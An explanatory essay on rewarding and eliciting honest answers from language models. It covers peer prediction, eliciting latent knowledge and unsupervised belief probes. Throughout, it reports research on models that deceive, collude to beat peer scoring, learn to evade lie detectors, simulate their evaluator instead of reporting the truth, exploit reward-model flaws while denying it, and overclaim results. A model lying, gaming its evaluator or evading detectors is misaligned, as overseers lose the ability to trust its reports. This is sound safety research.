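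The art study shows how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared error. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting can sensibly guess that it is cheap. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

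### Limits and proposed repairs

Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If every diner writes "enjoyed it" regardless of their experience, the site's forecast gives that answer a probability of 0.71, and everyone scores ln 0.71 = −0.34. Honest diners average −0.63, so they would all gain by agreeing to always write "enjoyed it". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium that pays the most, and they change the payments to make it focal. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which the players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers.

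Another repair pays two people only for what their answers reveal about each other across many questions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes a version built on a determinant, which for two possible answers is

P(both enjoyed it) × P(both disliked it) − P(only Mia enjoyed it) × P(only Tom enjoyed it)

For honest diners, the determinant is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. It drops to zero if either diner always gives the same answer. But the formula measures any shared information. Suppose half of the restaurants use white tablecloths, and Mia and Tom agree to write "enjoyed it" whenever they see one. The determinant rises to 0.25, although their reviews no longer depend on the food. An organiser could detect this by independently checking a few restaurants.

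Differences in people's starting beliefs cause another problem. Suppose Mia is a fan who was 90% sure that the restaurant was good. After one bad meal, she still thinks there is a 73% chance that Tom will enjoy his. If she falsely posts a good review, the site's forecast will be 71%, which is closer to her own estimate than the forecast after an honest review, so she does better by hiding her bad meal. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating the probabilities from past reviews and allowing for raters who start from different beliefs. The Bayesian truth serum doesn't need the organiser to know the starting beliefs, but it still assumes that people share them. The determinant method avoids assumptions about these beliefs, but it needs many comparable questions.

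Real impressions are also more detailed than a yes or no. A diner asked whether she enjoyed a meal has to decide how good it must be for her to say yes, and her best cutoff depends on the cutoffs other people use. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) found that most of the equilibria of well-known mechanisms disappear once the analysis accounts for this.

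### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to write its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source's score is

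ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The source earns 0.69 if reading its answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer, and loses 0.69 if reading it halves that probability. Participants take turns as source and target. Their answers include their reasoning, usually 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert first sees some of the same participants' earlier answers.

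For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct verdicts from a judging model worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

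However, the same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model that had not learned to deceive. The method removed lies that the researchers had added, which is weaker evidence that it can correct a model's own mistakes.

### Why a weak expert can work better

A judging model has to be able to identify correct answers. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, it did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the source makes little difference to a strong expert, which can predict the target's answer without help, while a weak expert relies on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more.

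The pattern has exceptions. In comparisons between honest and deceptive copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest answer higher 78.5% of the time, and one with 500 million did so 80.3% of the time. The rate was 44.3% for a 3-billion-parameter expert but 74.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method also worked on a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, again best with weaker experts.

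Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. With a 500-million-parameter expert, the peer-prediction scores correlated at 0.19 with whether each answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a judging model of that size. (Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for good scores.) The pattern is clearer in averages by subject. The scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and physics (0.75), had almost no relation to it in the humanities (0.02), and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56), where we would also expect many popular misconceptions.

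Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires large groups of participants and experts whose beliefs are independent draws from the same population. It guarantees only that a participant can gain at most a little by lying. Neither theorem guarantees that the honest answers are true, and both cover only one participant deviating at a time.

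Collusion can defeat the method in practice. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

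### Do language models count as independent peers?

Models can make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose an expert gives a 0.5 chance that the target will endorse the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice. The expert raises this to 0.9 if the source endorses the claim and lowers it to 0.2 if the source denies it. If the target then endorses the myth, a source that repeated it scores 0.59 and one that corrected it scores −0.92. A bare "no" can't help the expert predict the target's mistake, but a longer correction might, by explaining why people believe the myth.

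Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this kind of overlap occurs. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities, so choosing good models from different companies doesn't solve the problem.

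These figures somewhat overstate the effect of shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent guessers would agree more often than chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong, and traced some of the strongest agreement to flaws in the test. But there is also direct evidence of errors like the one about Philadelphia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when 22 models made mistakes, they tended to choose options with more widely read Wikipedia pages.

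Judges whose errors overlap provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges. If *n* judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Errors overlapped more among highly accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

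A few partly independent peers can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had Qwen3-235B produce 12 candidate solutions to each problem and chose among them by their agreement with other models. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, this method solved 56.7% of problems, the best result possible with those candidates, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's most common answer. Other models helped because their mistakes differed from Qwen's, while Qwen's own attempts often repeated the same mistakes. Copies of one model are therefore poor substitutes for independent peers. Different models work better, but mainly where their mistakes are scattered, as in mathematics.

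Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the surprisingly popular rule has a smaller expected advantage than majority voting in their setting. They argue that models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule fewer shared errors to correct. Their version also estimates what others will say from how often the models agree across a whole set of questions with the options shuffled, whereas the version used for Philadelphia asked directly. Such an estimate can't reflect the knowledge that a particular question has a tempting wrong answer. Since models are fairly good at predicting how a population will answer, asking them directly would be a better test of the rule.

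Ai and colleagues improve on majority voting by estimating each model's accuracy from the agreement between models and giving more accurate models more weight. With two options and independent errors, the best weight is ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), so a model that is right 90% of the time counts about five times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. The weighting doesn't help if the most accurate models share a mistake.

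Such mistakes can survive unanimous agreement. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of a large set of medical questions. When all eight agreed, the answer was still wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests, and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing them documents with evidence against their answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong verdicts on the standard tests and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Outside evidence therefore exposed some errors that agreement had hidden, though most remained. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method on examples with trusted answers before applying it to new ones. Even a system designed to work without known answers therefore needs a small set of them to measure how far its peers' errors overlap.

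## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to report its own beliefs?

A developer who has trusted answers to some questions can reward a model for giving them, hoping that it will also answer honestly when no trusted answer exists. But the model can earn the same reward by learning to say what its evaluator would judge correct. This differs visibly from honest answering only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

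### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show next if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage would look good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the footage alone. A sequence that lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens would look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

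The predictor must somehow take the picture into account, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on easy cases, including obvious tampering. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports where the predictor represents the diamond as being, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

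| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| A skilled theft | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows appear in the training data, and the two reporters give the same answers in both. If people mislabel some skilled thefts as safe, the human simulator scores better, because it predicts their mistakes. A system that used the human simulator's answers to choose its actions would again favour plans that fool the camera. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the developers would then depend on the system never finding a way to fool all of them.

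### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues gave the problem a formal treatment in June 2026. They describe the world as a network of causes and effects that includes the model's answer and its reward. A second network represents what the model believes about the world. Let *Y* be the fact in question and *o* everything the model observes. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if

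P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible answer *y*′

where the probabilities are the model's own. So an honest answer names the value that the model considers most likely. A model counts as honest only if all its answers are.

One of their examples is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a linesman's mistake, he says something false because he lacks information, but he is still honest. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he has misunderstood his situation.

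According to Theorem 4.1, a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations settle the fact and it is capable enough, meaning that it earns close to the highest possible reward however the environment changes. The proof builds on an earlier result that such a model must have learned the actual causes in its environment. As its performance approaches the best possible, its probabilities approach the correct ones, and once it gives the true answer a probability above one half, its best guess is right.

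This seems to support rewarding true answers. If we paid the first referee for every call that an infallible video review confirmed, he would do best to say what he believed, even though he would sometimes be wrong.

### What a fallible code reviewer rewards

Most evaluators are fallible. In the earlier example of an engineer who labels code, a model that judges the same code gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with her and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call the engineer's mistake learnable when, given what the model can see, her most likely verdict differs from the one most likely to be correct.

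Suppose she approves code with a certain timing bug 70% of the time. For such code, the expected reward is 0.7 for saying "correct" and 0.3 for saying "incorrect", so a model that detects the bug does best to say "correct". If she approved such code only 30% of the time, the model would do best to say "incorrect", which is true. With two possible answers, a reward for matching her verdict favours a false answer only when she is wrong more than half the time on code of that kind. But under a proper scoring rule, even a 30% chance that she is wrong would move the model's best answer away from the truth.

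By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator. Such a model earns the highest possible reward, which requires agreeing with the engineer. It also knows, by the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, that the code has a bug, so its answer is dishonest.

Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who judges all the training code correctly but would miss subtler bugs elsewhere. Throughout training, a model earns the same reward whether it says what is true or what she would conclude. If the training method selects models only by their reward, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which says what she would conclude.

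### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.1 applies to models that earn the highest possible reward, and real training often stops short of that. The strong students described earlier corrected some of their weak teachers' mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), some theories explain this by assuming that training constrains the student more than the teacher, or that training stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. Oh and colleagues cite work in which the student gains more the less closely it fits its teacher. A model can therefore be more honest than its reward encourages, but developers can't assume this will last as they train more capable models for longer.

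The theorem is also narrower than the phrase "evaluation simulator" suggests. Its proof shows only that the model gives the engineer's answer where she makes learnable mistakes in training. A model that was dishonest only about timing bugs would be consistent with the proof, since a single dishonest answer makes a model dishonest by definition. Experiments are needed to find out how far the dishonesty would spread to other questions.

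Theorem 5.2 shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Actual training methods find some solutions more readily than others, so a developer who knew that training favoured honesty could avoid the theorem's conclusion.

Both theorems assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider the possibility that a model may use different concepts from ours a crucial part of the problem. For example, a predictor might track what occupies every point in space but have no variable that corresponds directly to "the diamond is in the vault".

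### Which policy is easier to learn?

One reason for optimism is that a direct translator only has to express what the predictor has already computed about what happened to the diamond, while a human simulator also has to reproduce a person's reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting evidence from the OpenAI experiments on weak supervisors. Strong students recovered the right answers more reliably if they first trained on unlabeled material related to the task, presumably because this made the relevant concepts easier for them to use.

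But translating from an unfamiliar set of concepts could be complicated, and a language model has already learned from people's writing a lot about how they reason. Simulating their reasoning could then be the easier policy.

In early 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest for ways to make training favour translation. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and describes a way each main type of proposal could fail. The table gives five of these possible failures.

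| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Two situations can look the same on camera but differ in fact | The simulator uses the internal state to pick at random among the situations a person would think possible |
| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict people | A simulator contains a model of a person | The simulator stores that model in scrambled form |
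| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A person's conclusion flips when tampering becomes just too fast to see | Small changes inside the predictor may stand for large changes in the world, as when "not" enters a sentence |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | The two policies need different information | What a person will believe may take less information to work out than what is true |

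These failures are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor, however unusual, for which it would fail. Several of the failures also require simulation to be much simpler and faster than translation. So the contest showed that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but it didn't measure how often ordinary training produces a simulator. Experiments on whether models generalise from easy questions to hard ones don't settle this either. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites some in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, and others in which easy data helped little.

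### Rewards that use a model's internals

A developer can also base the reward on what happens inside the model. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, uses probes to detect names and other details that a model has made up and to score its corrections. But the model may learn to produce falsehoods that the probes miss.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built a set of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an AI system has information that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on a model's internal activations for 5% of the examples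 and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. These values represent a hurried rater who prefers the lie, and a more careful rater who steps in when the detector flags it.

If the detector caught a share *d* of lies at random, a lie would score 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* points on average, so telling the truth would score more once the detector caught over a third of lies. But a model that learned which lies escape the detector could get up to 2 points every time.

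Reinforcement learning sometimes produced models that lied in over 85% of their replies and evaded the lie detector. But it produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its honest starting point. Direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of replies, so the model has less chance to discover lies that evade the detector. Models trained this way consistently lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

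The Llama models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The lies were also easier to label than those in the diamond example, because each contradicted something in the conversation. Somebody training a detector for skilled thefts would need examples of thefts that people had failed to notice.

### When a program can check only one of the answers

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a model that reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If the model says "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward of *b* whenever it says "correct". It receives *r* if it says "buggy" and the program confirms that the function fails on its input.

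Suppose the model finds a working example with probability *p* when it tries. On a buggy function, its expected reward is *pr* for trying and *b* for calling the function correct, so trying has the higher expected reward only if *pr*/*b* is above 1. If *p* = 0.7 and *r* = *b*, the ratio is 0.7. Training then favours calling the function correct, even if the model can tell that something is wrong with it.

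Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the safe answer. They measured honesty by how often a model avoided the safe answer when it was wrong or unnecessary, for example by not calling a buggy function "correct". When the ratio started above 1, honesty never ended at 20% or below. When it started below 1, honesty usually ended that low, but some models recovered because training raised *p* in time. On one set of puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply and then returned to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. Comparison runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In these runs, getting better at the task did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed in all nine that had a ratio below 1.

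Rewarding models much more for finding bugs causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct functions to be correct after training, down from 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 2, the figures hardly changed. It worked better to reward honest verdicts generously at first and reduce the reward once the model had improved. On harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward. Models trained at that same reward level from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and later recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

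The models whose honesty collapsed on the easier puzzles could still tell the answers apart. A probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before training still ranked a random pair of puzzles with different answers correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But at its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models were now bluffing, so a developer who used it as a lie detector without recalibrating it would have missed most of the bluffs.

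### Telling a model how reliable its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues tried to use unreliable feedback by describing the evaluator to the model. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. If it was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned *s* points, with *s* varying between 0.5 and 1.5. The model also saw a label describing how easily the evaluator would accept false agreement. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for a strict evaluator.

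With these labels, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without them, and its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The rewards may explain why the labels helped. If *s* is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so training without labels doesn't favor the truth. Labels let a model learn that correcting the answer earns more whenever *s* is below 1, and extend this pattern to a stricter evaluator. The method therefore needs some evaluators who reward the truth, and accurate descriptions of how the others fail. The labels can't cover mistakes that the developers don't know their evaluators make.

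In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles. The model's score for even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8% without labels for the slant and to 64.8% with them, so labelling prevented a little under half of the drop.

### Asking for a separate confession

A model has an incentive to hide a fault if admitting it lowers the reward for the task. In late 2025 OpenAI trained models to produce a separate confession after the main answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model did the task, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to protect the main answer. But a judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and if the judge predictably misses some faults,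 training could teach the model to confess only to those the judge would notice.

Dietz and colleagues trained a separate set of weights to report honestly on the model's answers. These weights are off while the model answers and on when it reviews its answer, so training them can't change the main model's behaviour. The team tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One flaw was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations.

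| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the honest reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model had never learned the made-up flaws, so it could judge only by how the answers looked. The honest reviewer's much higher score suggests that it drew on knowledge inside the trained model. In some reviews it named the flaw it had exploited. A version trained without examples on topics related to reward exploitation did almost as well, flagging 96.3%.

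Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review prompts. Their training examples also raised the problem of easy and hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model reviews after seeing how the same model answered with and without instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, and the researchers kept only cases in which they could reliably tell what the model had done. The results are encouraging evidence that honesty can carry over from such cases to hidden ones, at least when training produced the hidden behaviour.

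### What honesty tests can detect

Ren and colleagues used the MASK benchmark to separate honesty from accuracy. It contains 1,500 situations that pressure a model to say something false. If a model answered neutral questions about the same fact inconsistently, they recorded no belief and did not count a false statement about it as a lie.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Models could also avoid the question, so a low rate of lying doesn't mean that a model usually told the truth. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. They also raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models,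 by 12.2% and 8.8% when they instructed the models to be truthful, and by 6.6% and 13.1% when they adjusted the models' internal activations.

MASK can catch a model that changes its answer under pressure, but an evaluation simulator that gave the same approved answer with and without pressure could get a perfect score. The benchmark also uses well-documented facts, on which evaluators are usually right.

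Newer models still differ widely in how often they overstate their results. *K-Bench* (2026) tested models on scientists' real requests to AI agents and recorded overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna overclaimed in 9.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were only 0.16 points apart. A model can overclaim without being dishonest, for example by failing to check its work. But such a large difference between similarly capable models suggests that developers can reduce overclaiming without waiting for more capable models.

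### Choosing the questions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pieces of code with engineers' verdicts, and 20 of them contain a timing bug that the engineers reliably miss. A perfect evaluation simulator agrees with all 1,000 verdicts, while an honest model that understands all the code agrees with only 980. Training on the full set favours the simulator, and so does a test that uses the same kind of verdicts. If the developer leaves out those 20 pieces, both models get a perfect score. This removes the incentive to simulate in Theorem 5.1, but the possibility of simulating in Theorem 5.2 remains.

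To find mislabeled samples, the developer could have a second team recheck a random selection with more time and better tools. If the corrections cluster in one kind of code, the developer should correct those labels or leave out that kind of code. Scattered mistakes matter less. Agreement among the engineers who first labeled the samples can't replace the recheck.

Leaving out questions can also distort training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one code model only on buggy functions, and within 30 updates the share of correct functions it labeled correct fell from 80% to zero. A developer who removes the buggy code that engineers misjudge should therefore check that the remaining samples still include enough of both correct and buggy code.

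Testing whether a model reports its own beliefs requires questions on which the truth and the evaluator's view differ. The developer could plant a timing bug in 50 new programs and confirm that ordinary reviewers approve most of them. An honest model that recognises the bug would flag all 50, while a model that predicts the reviewers' verdict would flag none. A model that didn't understand the bug would also flag none, so the developer should ask what each program will do on an input that triggers it. If a model correctly predicts the crash but still calls the program correct, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

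Developers have to keep these programs out of training, or the model may learn to flag that one bug without becoming more honest about others. Even a perfect score covers only bugs that people know how to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for AI systems that do safety research. Developers might train a system to predict the results of experiments that people can run, and hope that it can also predict whether a model will scheme once people are using it. To rely on this without checking the harder predictions, they would need a theory of generalisation that lets them predict when honesty on one kind of question carries over to another.

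## Can a model's own belief be found without anyone supplying the right answers?

Planted bugs test a model's honesty only on bugs that people know how to plant. To go beyond these cases, some researchers have tried to find what a model believes without using any labels of true and false. If this worked, evaluators' mistakes could not affect the results, because the method would not use their verdicts. But the researchers need some other way to recognise a belief.

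### What would count as a belief

An economist can find out what a person believes by paying her for forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the payment and may not care about money. However, researchers can inspect and edit everything a model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and they judge any candidate by four standards:

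- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should know about, the state usually matches the facts.
- Coherence: a claim and its negation get opposite readings, and rewording a claim doesn't change its reading.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for geography, arithmetic and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write. If researchers edit the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should give worse advice for a rainy day.

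A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and a model's estimates of public opinion could meet them too. Suppose again that a model gives the myth about lightning a probability of 0.05 but expects 70% of people to accept it. Most people know, for example, that Paris is in France, so the model's estimates of public opinion will match the facts on most settled questions. They are coherent, since 30% must reject the myth if 70% accept it. They can cover any subject, and the model uses them to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that satisfy coherence and coincide with truth on the usual test questions.

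Researchers can separate a model's own belief from its estimate of public opinion by testing how the model uses each one, if they choose the right task. For the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, editing the model's estimate of public opinion should change its forecast of a survey, while editing its own belief should change its advice on whether a tower that lightning has already hit still needs a conductor.

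### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for beliefs in models' answers instead of their internals. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, three prompts asked the model how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether one number between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, could account for all 16 answers. They assumed that

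log odds of deciding "yes" = α + β × log odds of the belief

where each prompt has its own α and a positive β.

For the most capable models, the belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well, putting cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best models just once for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking whenever the event's probability is above one third, but these models often needed more confidence to take such a bet than to follow an instruction to act above one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared on this, came closest to treating the two alike.

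This gives some support to the MASK benchmark, which treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its belief. But an evaluation simulator would also pass if it based both its probabilities and its decisions on what its evaluator would conclude.

A model's beliefs can also differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. A method that looks for "the model's belief" may therefore find only what the model believes at one point in its reasoning.

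### Searching for consistency

In 2022, a year before the OpenAI experiments with weak supervisors, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It uses coherence to find a belief:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no".
2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
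3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself no longer sets them apart.
4. Fit a probe that converts the activations into a probability that each statement is true.

Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability for the "yes" statement and *p*⁻ its probability for the "no" statement. The fitting minimises the average over all questions of

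(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss. The formula doesn't include the right answer. The table gives the loss for probes that read different things, on the question of whether lightning never strikes the same place twice.

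| What the probe reads | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own belief | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The share of people who accept the myth | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| The answer most people would give | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The formula rules out the empty probe. But it scores the majority's answer slightly higher than the model's own belief, because a majority verdict is always definite, while the model's belief is somewhat uncertain.

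Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model didn't fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so it could recover answers that the model no longer gave. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. For the evaluation, the researchers used the right answers to choose the more accurate labelling.

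### Why other people's opinions pass the same test

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be just as consistent. For any such feature, a probe can give 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The feature the probe finds depends on which one stands out most in the activations.

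Farquhar and colleagues then gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review, positive or negative, from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The activations still differed according to the review's real sentiment, so the model had represented both.

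In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. When given new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would give, even though the prompt did not include her answer for those texts. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

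These probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film experiment, a probe could have checked only whether two words in the prompt matched. Their wider argument doesn't depend on whether the probes detected her beliefs. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic would not exclude them.

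### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried another route, called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a whole set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

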